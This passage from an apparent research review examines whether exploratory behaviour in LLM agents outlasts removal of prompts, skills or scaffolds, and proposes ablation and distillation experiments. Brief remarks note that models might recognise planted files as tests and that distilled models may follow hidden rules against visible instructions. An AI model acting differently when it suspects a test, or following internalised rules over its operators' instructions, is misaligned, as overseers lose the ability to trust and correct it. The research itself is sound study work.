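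### Where a deleted instruction can survive

Deleting Voyager's curriculum would have left other exploration instructions in place. Its code-writing prompt includes a function that walks in one direction until it finds something, along with advice to call the function frequently when the agent cannot find something and to choose a new random direction each time. GPT-4 wrote such calls into the programs it saved in the skill library. For example, the saved program for filling a bucket explores until there is water nearby, so an agent that reuses it will wander even if its current prompt does not mention exploring.

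A skill library can also carry behaviour from one scaffold to another. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without Voyager's library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it. These results measure task success rather than exploration, but saved programs that search for things could transfer exploratory behaviour in the same way.

An agent's notes can preserve an instruction after the experimenter deletes it from the prompt. If the agent has written "keep checking unopened folders" in its memory, it will read those words again at the next step. The conversation history can also sustain exploration, because a long record of exploratory actions gives the model a pattern to continue.

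To test whether saved notes keep an agent exploring after the exploration prompt is removed, an experimenter can give notes from an exploring run to a fresh agent whose prompt never mentioned exploration, and equally long notes from a non-exploring run to another. If the agent with the exploring run's notes explores more, the notes are contributing to the behavior. Repeating the test with all goals removed from the notes, leaving only facts, shows whether the agent is following an old instruction or using the recorded information.

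Tool descriptions are harder to clean because the agent needs them to act. A sentence recommending a search tool "whenever you are unsure" is an exploration instruction, and a sample command that lists every file in a directory is, in effect, one too. The experimenter can replace such commands with ones that use the same syntax but reveal nothing new, such as printing the date. The experimenter also needs to reset files, because a half-finished script or a list of unread documents in the working directory can act as instructions to the next agent.

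### Agents with no task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models without assigning them a task: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 18 runs, three per model, lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the system immediately started the next cycle with that note. The agent could also save memories and send messages to a human operator.

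Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One run of o3, for instance, designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies and wrote a simulation of it, although it could not run the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote mostly about its own nature.

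The patterns depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, all three runs of Opus 4.1 were philosophical, and Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Szeider used sampling temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which leave little randomness, so a model's three runs may be more alike than they would be under ordinary settings.

The runs had no assigned task, but their scaffold prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and adds that it must "proactively choose what to explore". The agents seem to have picked this up. The o3 agent mentioned above set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", and an Opus agent described its purpose as exploring freely. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

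The system could also discourage repetition by comparing the agent's reflections across cycles. It issued an advisory warning if their similarity exceeded 70%, and a stronger one at 80%. These warnings rarely appeared within ten cycles, so they probably had little effect on the results, but they would matter more in longer runs. The loop itself affected the agent's behavior throughout, because the system restarted the agent even when it had nothing more to do.

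It is also unclear what these agents could have explored, since they had a memory and an operator but no outside world. Szeider counted memory operations, messages and characters of text, which measure how active the agents were but cannot show how widely they explored.

*Look Before You Leap* measures coverage without a task by placing models in three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps and asking them to explore freely. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, while three open models without further training found between 22% and 31%. In the simulated household, GPT-4.1 stopped after about 25 steps with 52% of the checkpoints, while Opus 4.5 continued for about 62 steps and found 97%. Agents that are free to stop often do so early, even when prompted to explore. Given the differences between models, newer ones may not behave like those already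 tested.

The missing comparison would combine Szeider's loop with a world that has countable places, and vary the wording:

| Arm | How the prompt describes the agent | What exploration in this arm would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Designed for continuous exploration" | Nothing by itself, since the prompt asks for it |
| Neutral | Designed for continuous operation, free to choose what to do | A tendency of the model, or of the loop |
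| Other activity | Designed for continuous maintenance | A tendency strong enough to compete with another purpose |
| Blank | No description, only the tools | A tendency that needs no stated purpose |

Every arm would have a stop command, no similarity warnings, and an operator who always sends the same neutral reply. In half of the runs, the system would erase the memory and the note between cycles. A program that picks tool calls at random would provide the coverage baseline. Twenty runs per model and arm would be a reasonable start, since three runs cannot distinguish an agent that always explores from one that usually does.

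The comparison should record when each agent stops as well as where it goes. If agents in the neutral and blank arms stop almost at once, Szeider's loop was probably responsible for much of the activity. If they continue but stay in one place, they tend to keep busy rather than explore. In the maintenance arm, only visits to places that maintenance does not require should count as exploration.

### Solutions that agents see and ignore

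A more direct test is to put something useful where the agent will come across it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults to repair) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command that, according to the help page, "returns the complete solution to this task".

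The researchers use the term environmental curiosity for an agent's capacity to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They separate discovery, in which the solution appears in the output of one of the agent's commands, from interaction, in which a command refers to the solution, for example by opening or running it. Agents made n = 10 attempts at each task. If c of those attempts included an interaction, the estimated chance of at least one interaction in k attempts is

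interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent interacts in 2 of its 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 0.2 and interaction@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. The formula for discovery is the same. The value at k = 1 describes a typical attempt, while a large k can make rare behaviour look common.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with high reasoning effort.

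| Tasks | Saw the solution | Interacted with it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.54% | 0.53% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

The gap was largest in AppWorld, where the agent saw the description of the solution command in nearly every attempt but used the command in only about one in 190. Other models also rarely used it. GLM-4.7 saw the description in every attempt and used the command in 0.3%. The highest rate was 6.3%, for a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had fine-tuned on command-line tasks.

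The prompts asked for exploration, so the discovery figures do not measure spontaneous exploration. The AppWorld prompt requires the agent to open the help page before doing anything else. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt requires it to explore first and then investigate every file it discovers. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b left the planted file alone in 54% of the Terminal-Bench attempts in which it had seen the file, despite the explicit instruction to investigate it.

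### Taking the exploration wording away

Engländer and colleagues also compared five Terminal-Bench prompts on gpt-oss-120b, which makes theirs the closest of these studies to an ablation of exploration wording.

| Prompt | Interacted with the planted solution | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| With an instruction to explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| With instructions to explore and be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
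| With instructions to explore and reflect on each result | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| With instructions to explore and investigate every file | 37.1% | 44.5% |

The table can be read from bottom to top as a removal experiment. Removing the instructions to investigate every file and to explore reduces the interaction rate by 14 percentage points, to 62% of its original value. A sizeable part of the behaviour therefore did not depend on the exploration wording.

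That remainder may not be the model's own tendency, because the base prompt still contains an example command that lists all the files in a directory, including hidden ones. An agent that copies the example will see the planted file. The comparison also lacks a control with neutral text of equal length. It doesn't report discovery rates for each prompt, so agents with the base prompt may have responded to the file less often, or fewer of them may have seen it. As printed, the reflection prompt also includes the instruction to investigate every file, so its row does not isolate the effect of reflection.

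A well-timed instruction had a larger effect than general advice. When the system prompted agents to reflect just after they first saw the file, interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. When the task itself instructed them to find and run the file, interaction reached 95% and success rose to 81.7%. The agents could usually use the solution, so lack of ability explains little of their failure to interact with the file.

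### When a removal increases exploration

Removing a tool from a scaffold can increase exploration. Engländer and colleagues found this on SWE-Bench Verified when they compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a tool for editing files. They made the comparison in two scaffolds, Terminus and SWE-agent, with gpt-oss-120b and a version of Command A Reasoning that they had fine-tuned on software tasks.

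| Model and scaffold | Interaction with the editor | Interaction without it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuned Command A, Terminus | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuned Command A, SWE-agent | 5.4% | 11.1% |

Agents without the editor interacted with the solution more often in every case. The researchers say the rate roughly doubled, which fits SWE-agent but overstates the change in Terminus. The discovery rate was at least 87.9% in every condition, and agents without the editor still interacted more often when only attempts in which the agent saw the file are counted. The researchers conjecture that an agent with an editor starts using it right away, while an agent with only a command line has to look at its surroundings first.

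Another possibility is that agents without the editor needed more help. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original tasks with the editor and only 5.8% without it. A stuck agent has more reason to open an unfamiliar file, which would be instrumental exploration. Comparing only tasks the agent can solve in both conditions would reduce this difference. Testing a dummy tool with an equally long description but no use in the task would show whether the editor's usefulness matters or only the presence of another option.

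The ablation series therefore needs separate arms for tools. If an experimenter removes a curriculum and an editor together, the exploration lost by removing the curriculum and the exploration gained by removing the editor may cancel out, and the agent will appear to have kept all of its exploration. Logging also has to cover every tool, or it will miss files opened through the editor.

Reasoning effort can hide a change in the same way. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 11.1% of attempts at low effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. It also discovered the solution more often at higher effort, but even among attempts where it saw the file, interaction rose from 17.7% to 45.7%. In AppWorld, interaction stayed near zero at every effort level. An experimenter who removes a prompt and also lowers the reasoning budget cannot tell which change reduced exploration.

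Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed interaction on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that sampling randomness was not the main reason agents opened the file.

Narrow training may also reduce this kind of investigation. A version of Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on AppWorld's training tasks succeeded in 44.2% of single attempts on AppWorld, compared with 34.5% for a version fine-tuned on a wider range of command-line tasks. But the narrowly trained version used the solution command in only 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the broadly trained one. Over ten attempts, these rates rose to 26.9% and 41.5%, and the broadly trained version also solved slightly more of the tasks at least once.

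The study compares two kinds of fine-tuning but does not report how often the model interacted with solutions before either, so it does not show that narrow training removed an existing tendency. Both versions learned from the shortest successful attempts at each task, which could teach an agent to avoid detours. The researchers also tried three training methods intended to increase interaction, including one that removed and restored files during a task, but none worked. Finding out whether training can move prompted exploration into the weights requires a separate test without the prompt.

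### Lack of curiosity or adherence to the task

An agent that ignores a planted solution may have no interest in unexpected things, or it may be doing what the user asked, which was to repair a program or send a message. A cautious agent could also regard an unexplained answer file as a trap, a form of cheating or somebody else's property.

To check whether agents deliberately avoided the solutions they discovered, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' written reasoning over the three turns after each discovery. The classifier found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 78.3% of the attempts where it saw but did not use it, and mentioned it without investigating in another 21.0%. On Terminal-Bench, the corresponding figures were 50.0% and 44.6%, and the agent expressed a preference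 for its own approach in 4.9% of cases.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution about as often when the file was named "README.md", which agents routinely open, as when it was named "solution.sh". This is further evidence against avoidance, because an agent that avoided answers that looked like cheating should have opened "README.md" more often.

Deliberate rejection therefore seems uncommon, but an agent that has learned to look only for what its plan requires will pass over a useful file without deciding to reject it or mentioning it. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of why an agent acted, and the classifier had no separate category for an agent that thinks the file is off limits. A model might recognise the planted file as part of a test.

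"Curiosity" is too broad a term for what this test measures. The planted solution is useful for the task, so opening it would be instrumental exploration. Ignoring it is evidence that the agent is poor at noticing unexpected help, but only weak evidence about whether the agent would open a file that is merely unfamiliar. An agent could score zero on this test and still browse irrelevant folders after finishing its work.

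Varying the planted file and the permission to use it would help separate these possibilities:

| Explanation | Solution, with permission to use any file | Solution, with a reminder to reflect | Unfamiliar file with no use for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks it should not use the solution | Interaction rises sharply | Little change | Opened about as often as an ordinary file |
| The agent follows its plan and overlooks the file | Little change | Interaction rises sharply | Rarely opened |
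| The agent explores only for the sake of the task | High whenever it sees that the file could help | High | Rarely opened once its label shows that it is useless |
| The agent seeks novelty | High | High | Opened more often than an equally useless file of a familiar kind |

The permission should cover all files equally, because a sentence that points to the solution would be an instruction to use it. The experimenter should also count opening a file separately from running it. An agent that reads the solution and then does the work itself has explored its surroundings and kept to the task. Counting the two actions together would make it indistinguishable from an agent that copied the answer.

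## Training with a scaffold and testing without it

Deleting a prompt removes its influence only if the model was never trained on the behaviour the prompt produced. Training on that behaviour may build some of it into the weights, and testing the model without the prompt can measure how much.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it, or a teacher model, behaves with that prompt. In the version that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student learns from its own attempts. If the prompt c asked for exploration, one round of training would go as follows:

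1. The student receives a task x without c and writes a response y.
2. The teacher, which can be a frozen copy of the same model, receives c, x and y. It writes nothing, but gives its probabilities for the next fragment of text at every position in y.
3. The training algorithm compares these with the student's probabilities at the same positions and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer.

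The loss is the average over all positions t of the divergence

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ q · log(q / p)

where q is the student's probability for a fragment given x and the text so far, p is the teacher's probability given c as well, and the sum runs over the possible fragments. Suppose the next step is either to open an unfamiliar file or to finish. The student opens the file with probability 0.2 and the prompted teacher with probability 0.6. The divergence is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.33, and it falls to zero as the student's probability of opening the file rises to 0.6.

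In older versions, the teacher writes the responses and the algorithm minimises KL(teacher ‖ student) instead, which could matter for exploration. If the teacher opens each of four folders equally often and the student always opens the first, KL(student ‖ teacher) is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, but KL(teacher ‖ student) is infinite. A student too small to copy the teacher exactly might learn from the newer version to open a folder, but not to vary its choice. Comparing which folders the student opens across repeated runs would show whether this happens.

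A distilled model can do better without the prompt than the original model does with it. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, a small model succeeded 6.3% of the time unaided and 31.4% with a prompt containing lessons from earlier games. After distillation, it succeeded 38.3% of the time without the prompt, compared with 35.2% for the older method.

Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied context distillation to tool-using agents in *Memento No More*. They removed each section of the hints from the student's prompt with a probability of 0.9 rather than 1, so that the agent would keep attending to its prompt. After three rounds, their agent completed 90.3% of a set of office tasks without hints, while the untrained model completed 81.3% with all the hints in its prompt. They warn that people can't read hints in the weights as they can in a prompt, which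 makes it harder to check which ones the agent is following.

### Keeping the prompt during training

When the scaffold prompt is present throughout training, reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely given that prompt, but the reward never depends on what the agent does without it. The agent may have learned to explore in general or only when told to, and the training results would look the same either way.

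*Look Before You Leap* leaves open whether its agents would still explore without being told to. Its training alternates between steps rewarded for coverage and steps rewarded for completing tasks, and the resulting agents explored more widely than agents trained on tasks alone. But both the coverage training and the coverage test included a general instruction to explore. Repeating the test without that instruction would show whether the agents still need it.

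Other methods withdraw skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load into its context, during reinforcement learning. *SKILL0* (2026) starts with skills in the prompt and removes each one once the agent no longer benefits from it, until none are left. *SIRI* (2026) trains the agent to reproduce, without skills, the actions it took with them, but only where the skill raised the task return. Both select skills by whether they help with the task, so they would probably discard an instruction to explore if it did not help.

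In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The models solved tasks with a skill in the prompt, then trained on their own successful transcripts, with the skill either kept in the input or deleted. All were then tested without the skill. On simulated household tasks, the smaller model's success rate rose from 39.4% before training to 76.3% after training with the skill kept. Deleting the skill from the training input added 3.8 to 8.0 points over keeping it, across six combinations of model and task.

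Much of the benefit can therefore persist without the prompt, even if the prompt was present throughout training. But some of the benefit must come from practice at the tasks, and the comparison has no arm trained on transcripts produced without a skill.

Keeping the scaffold in the training data can also teach an agent to try to load it. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained models on real transcripts in which agents had loaded skills. For one version, they removed the loading command, the skill's text and any remarks about it, but kept the actions that followed. They then measured how often each model tried to load a skill when the skill's content was unavailable.

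| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Scaffold kept in the transcripts | 44.5% | 59.5% |
| Scaffold cut out | 2.6% | 0.9% |

An agent trained with a curriculum tool might keep calling the tool after its removal, and a log that counts every action would record those failed calls as exploration. Only successful visits to places or files should count as exploration.

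Cutting out the scaffold also made the smaller model load specialised skills that it still needed less often, and the rate fell from 50.0% to 13.2%. Adding some intact transcripts restored the rate to 52.6%, but raised the rate of unnecessary loading from 2.6% to 19.5%.

It is less clear whether the content of particular skills moved into the weights. A language model judge preferred the smaller trained model's work to the untrained model's in 82.8% of cases overall and in 82.2% of cases involving skills absent from the training set. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from imitating competent agents in general. The study used one training run per condition and replayed recorded tool results instead of running the agents' commands. Replaying results could not measure exploration, because an agent that opened a different file would have received the result of whatever the original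 agent did next.

### References to a prompt that is no longer there

An agent's written reasoning can reveal where its behaviour came from. When Liu, He and colleagues deleted the skill from the training input, the trained models referred to the missing skill in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. One training transcript contains the sentence "According to the task guidance, I need to create it", which makes no sense without the guidance. If an agent without an exploration prompt writes that it is opening the remaining folders "as instructed", it has probably learned the instruction from its training data.

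The tendency may still come from the scaffold even if the model makes no such remarks, because training can make them much rarer. The researchers trained a detector to find sentences that depended on the missing skill, and excluded those sentences from the loss. References to the skill fell by between 72.5% and 94.6%, while task success stayed about the same. Telling the model not to mention the skill while it produced the transcripts raised the share with unsupported references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the model began to mention the ban.

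### Harness-Zero and the recovery of behaviour

Task success can't show which behaviours a model has kept. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed a specialised scaffold, which they call a harness, and then measured each behaviour separately on tasks covering spreadsheets, everyday apps and chemistry.

During training, the student model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked with a minimal scaffold that let it run only command-line instructions. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, consulted the specialised scaffold's rules and reviewed each step before it took effect. It could replace a step with a better one that the student could carry out itself. The student then trained on the corrected transcripts. Its average success rate with only the minimal scaffold rose from 23.3% to 44.3%. The untrained model reached 41.7% with the specialised scaffold.

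To find behaviours that came from the scaffold, the researchers took each of its rules and wrote a program that checks a transcript for the corresponding pattern. The check looks for the behaviour rather than a particular tool, so an equivalent command counts after the tool has gone. They ran the untrained model on the same test tasks with and without the specialised scaffold, and selected the tasks in which the pattern appeared only with it. They dropped any pattern with fewer than ten such tasks and merged checks that always gave the same result. The recovery rate is then

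recovery = selected tasks where the trained model shows the pattern / all selected tasks

This left 28 patterns, with an average recovery of 82.3%. Recovery averaged about 90% for the six chemistry patterns, 85% for the 18 spreadsheet patterns and 59% for the four app patterns. The table gives examples from across the range.

| Domain | Pattern | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Look through sheets and headers before editing | 32/32 (100%) |
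| Spreadsheets | Inspect the output area and examples before writing | 14/18 (78%) |
| Spreadsheets | Stop checking once a valid file is saved | 21/28 (75%) |
| Spreadsheets | Put text, numbers and dates in a standard form before matching them | 6/10 (60%) |
| Chemistry | Check every structure with software | 60/60 (100%) |
| Chemistry | List at least three candidate answers | 59/88 (67%) |
| Apps | Avoid repeating a failed call unchanged | 22/31 (71%) |
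| Apps | Read data back after changing it | 6/12 (50%) |
| Apps | Fetch every page of results, not only the first | 21/53 (40%) |

Several of these patterns involve gathering information, but all of them serve the task. A scaffold can also train an agent to gather less information, as the rule about stopping shows.

The recovery rate has a weakness that matters more for exploration than for most procedures. The untrained model scores 0% without the scaffold because the researchers chose the tasks in which it had not shown the pattern. Suppose a model opens an unnecessary file in 30% of runs, whether or not a prompt asks it to. In 100 tasks, the behaviour will appear only in the prompted run about 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21 times. That is enough to pass the threshold of ten, and running the untrained model again on those tasks without the scaffold would give a recovery rate of about 30%. The strict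 procedures in the table are less likely to appear at random, but fresh runs of the untrained model would show how often they do.

### Scoring an exploration pattern

The same method could score a pattern such as opening files that the task does not need:

1. Before any run, list the files that each task requires.
2. Write a check that returns "yes" if the agent reads the contents of a file that is not on the list. Directory listings and failed attempts do not count.
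3. Run the untrained model on every task with and without the exploration prompt, and select the tasks in which only the prompted run gets a "yes".
4. Run the trained model on the selected tasks without the prompt. Run the untrained model again with it, and run a control that trained on transcripts produced under a neutral prompt.

With invented figures, suppose there are 40 selected tasks and the trained model opens an unnecessary file in 26 of them. Its recovery rate is 65%. In the fresh runs, the control does so in 22 and the prompted model in 32. The share of the prompt's effect that training moved into the weights is then

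(26 − 22) / (32 − 22) = 0.4

The control matters because training on agent transcripts can change how much a model explores even if nobody asked for exploration. A yes/no check gives the same score to an agent that opens one unnecessary file and one that opens forty, so the experimenter should also report the number of files.

### Restoring the prompt

Restoring a prompt that was distilled into a model can lower the model's accuracy, though it should make little difference if the model has absorbed the prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each model with and without its old prompt. In eight combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that had been correct without it. The table shows success rates for four of the combinations, including one in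 which the prompt still helped.

| Task and model | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompt restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4B model | 65.6% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 52.6% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 4B model | 5.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3B | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7B student of a 4B teacher | 0.0% | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% |

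This happens because the loss compares the teacher with the student only when the student has no prompt, so it doesn't constrain what the student does with a prompt. The same weights produce both behaviours, so training the student without the prompt can disrupt how it behaves with the prompt.

Each combination had only one training run. The rate of overturned answers is also hard to interpret in the games, where some successes would turn into failures on a second attempt even without a prompt. The medical results are clearer because the models always produced their most probable output. The prompt overturned 15.7% of the Llama model's correct medical answers.

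A persistence experiment should therefore restore the scaffold as well as remove it. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether the trained model still responds to the prompt in the same way, and a change in that response can make the retention ratio misleading. Suppose the untrained model opens 50 files with an exploration prompt, and a control trained on neutral transcripts opens 20 without one. The distilled model opens 35 without the prompt and only 30 with it restored. Using the restored run as the "continued" arm gives a ratio of (35 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 1.5, although the distilled model explores far less than the prompted original. Using the prompted original as that arm instead gives (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5. Reporting both ratios shows that training changed the model's response to the prompt.

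If restoring the prompt increases exploration, the model has probably absorbed only part of the prompt's effect. If exploration doesn't change, the model may have absorbed the whole effect, or it may have learned to ignore prompts of that kind. An opposing instruction, such as "open only the files this task requires", would help distinguish these two cases and test whether an operator can still switch the exploration off. Liu, He and colleagues warn that a model that recalls rules absent from its prompt may keep following them when its visible instructions conflict with them.

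Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second term to the loss, which pulls the model's prompted output towards its unprompted output. The rate of overturned answers fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. This method belongs in a separate arm of a persistence experiment, because it trains away the difference that restoring the prompt is meant to measure. It can also remove a useful response to the prompt. In the last row of the table, it lowered the success rate from 86.5% to 70.1% when the prompt was restored.

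### PAPRIKA and learning to gather information

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to exploration in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*. They used their method, PAPRIKA, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten groups of text tasks in which the agent has to uncover hidden information. The tasks include twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, murder mysteries and a bandit task, in which the agent tries options with unknown payoffs and then names the best.

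For most training tasks, the model made 20 attempts, with sampling settings that encouraged variety. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns on each task with one that failed or took much longer. They trained the model to imitate the faster successful attempts, then to prefer them to the attempts they were paired with. After training on about 22,500 attempts, the model's average success rate was 47% higher than its original value, in relative terms.

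To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine of the ten task groups and tested it on the one left out. Success on the bandit task rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, but performance on Mastermind, a code-guessing game, barely improved. Some of what the model learned about gathering information therefore carried over to tasks with different rules, though not equally to all of them.

The tests did not remove an exploration prompt. The prompt still described a task that required information, and the agent still had a reason to look for it. The sampling temperature did drop, from 1.5 during data collection to 0.7 in the tests, so the gains did not depend on keeping the high randomness that had produced the training data.

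The training also favoured the shorter of two successful attempts, which discourages questions that are interesting but unnecessary for the task. Tajwar and colleagues distinguish this from intrinsic motivation, because their agent should gather only the information a task requires. The results show that the skill transfers, but not whether the agent would investigate anything for its own sake. To test this, one could tell the agent the answer at the start of a game and let it keep asking questions without penalty. If it asked fewer questions than the untrained model, that would suggest it had learned to stop when further information was useless.

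*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) extends the idea by training across several attempts at a task, so that the agent can use what it learns in early attempts to do better in later ones. It reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a shopping task, and better results on unfamiliar tasks. Like PAPRIKA, it measures exploration through task success. Of the 2026 successors, *Look Before You Leap* is the most relevant here because it measures coverage directly.

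### An experiment on exploratory tendencies

Most of this work measures procedures and task success. None of these studies trained a model on prompted exploration, deleted the prompt, and counted what the model investigated beyond the needs of its task. Such an experiment could combine their methods in four training arms:

| Training data | What the arm is for |
|---|---|
| Transcripts produced with an exploration prompt, which is then deleted | Tests whether prompted exploration enters the weights |
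| The same transcripts with the prompt kept | Shows whether training has to delete the prompt for exploration to outlast it |
| The same transcripts with the prompt deleted and sentences that refer to it excluded from the loss | Shows whether exploration survives without the learned references |
| Transcripts produced with a neutral prompt | Measures the effect of training on agent transcripts in general |

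The experimenter would test every arm and the untrained model with no prompt, with the exploration prompt, and with an instruction to open only what the task requires.

Selecting transcripts by task success could bias the result. An agent that explores widely is more likely to run out of turns, so keeping only the successful runs would remove some of the behaviour the experiment is meant to teach. Keeping every run may lower task success only slightly. When Ye, Lu and colleagues trained on all their spreadsheet transcripts instead of only the successful ones, success fell from 44.0% to 43.0%.

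As with frozen policies, the test should also include unfamiliar settings. For example, an agent that learned to explore by listing a directory and reading every file could not repeat that routine in a text-based household.

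## Finding out why an agent still explores

When an agent still explores after a bonus or scaffold is removed, the first explanation to test is instrumental exploration, because training on task reward alone can produce it. If the exploration is instrumental, changing how useful the information is should change how much the agent explores.

### Agents that explore without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximise task reward and tested whether they would still explore. In one task, the agent repeatedly chose among three bandit arms, each with a hidden probability of paying out. After every round, the environment had a 1 in n chance of drawing new probabilities, so what the agent had learned stayed useful for n rounds on average. Rentschler and Roberts call each period between draws a block. In the other task,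 a version of Frozen Lake, the grid stayed the same for an average of n attempts.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The training data came from random actions. The table gives the agent's reward on a scale where 0 is a random policy's average reward and 1 is an oracle's.

| Mean block length | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
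|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The agent also needed memory. With a mean block length of 30, reducing its record from 1,024 fragments of text to 32 lowered the bandit score to −0.052. In Frozen Lake, where each attempt takes many steps, reducing the record to 256 was enough to lower the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

These scores measure exploration only indirectly. When a block lasts one round on average, even an agent that explores perfectly has little chance to use what it learns. Two standard bandit methods that explore by design scored slightly below zero at that length. The fall from 0.704 to 0.043 therefore shows that exploration stopped being useful, but the agent may still have been exploring.

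Rentschler and Roberts also mapped where the agent went in one Frozen Lake grid over ten trials. In the first three attempts, it spent 85% of its steps in the starting cell and the cell next to it, about 9% in holes, and none at the goal. From the eighth attempt on, it spent 0.2% of its steps in holes and 2.1% at the goal. The agent evidently used what it had learned, although it explored less broadly at first than the researchers' phrase "broad range of states" suggests.

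An experimenter can test for persistent exploration by varying the block length and counting the arms or cells the agent tries, rather than measuring its reward. The agent needs some indication of how long the block will last, such as an input number that was accurate in training. An agent that explores instrumentally should try fewer unfamiliar options when the number is 1 than when it is 30, while a novelty-seeking agent should try them in both cases.

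An agent can learn quite sophisticated exploration from task reward alone. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network this way, and it learned to choose informative experiments when it had to work out what causes what. Therefore, if an agent still investigates methodically after a bonus is removed, that is not evidence that the bonus taught it to investigate.

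### When later rewards do not count

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to require long-horizon credit assignment, where rewards in later rounds count towards the value of an earlier action. Without it, training does not reward the agent for accepting a worse result now to gain information. Yet when they removed this credit in the bandit task, the agent's performance hardly changed.

One explanation for the continued exploration is that the agent behaves like Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible payout probability for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. Suppose an arm has paid out once in two pulls. Its true probability could be almost anything, so the draws vary widely and the method sometimes picks it over an arm that has done better. After 500 payouts in 1,000 pulls, nearly every draw is close to 0.5. The method therefore explores while evidence is scarce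 and stops by itself, without calculating what the information is worth.

A network trained to predict immediate reward would normally learn an average, which does not vary like a random draw. But Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer, the type of network used in language models, can produce estimates that depend on its context so irregularly that they act like random draws. In repeated trials with the same arms, the agent's choices varied at first and became more uniform as it gained experience. The trials started from different random histories, which may also explain some of the early variety. Rentschler and Roberts say their explanation has no theoretical proof.

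In Frozen Lake, however, removing the credit lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating rewards many steps ahead.

The proposed kind of exploration, which comes from irregular estimates, would be hard to classify in a persistence experiment. It isn't instrumental, because training never connected it with later reward. But it would also continue when the agent always takes its most probable action, which is the usual check for randomness. Reordering the agent's past results could reveal it. In a bandit with fixed probabilities, the order of those results carries no information, so an agent that weighs the evidence should make the same choice after any reordering. An agent that relies on irregular estimates will often change its choice.

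### Exploration from retrying

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, describe another route to exploration without a bonus. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M tries:

J = E[max(μ(A₁), …, μ(A_M))]

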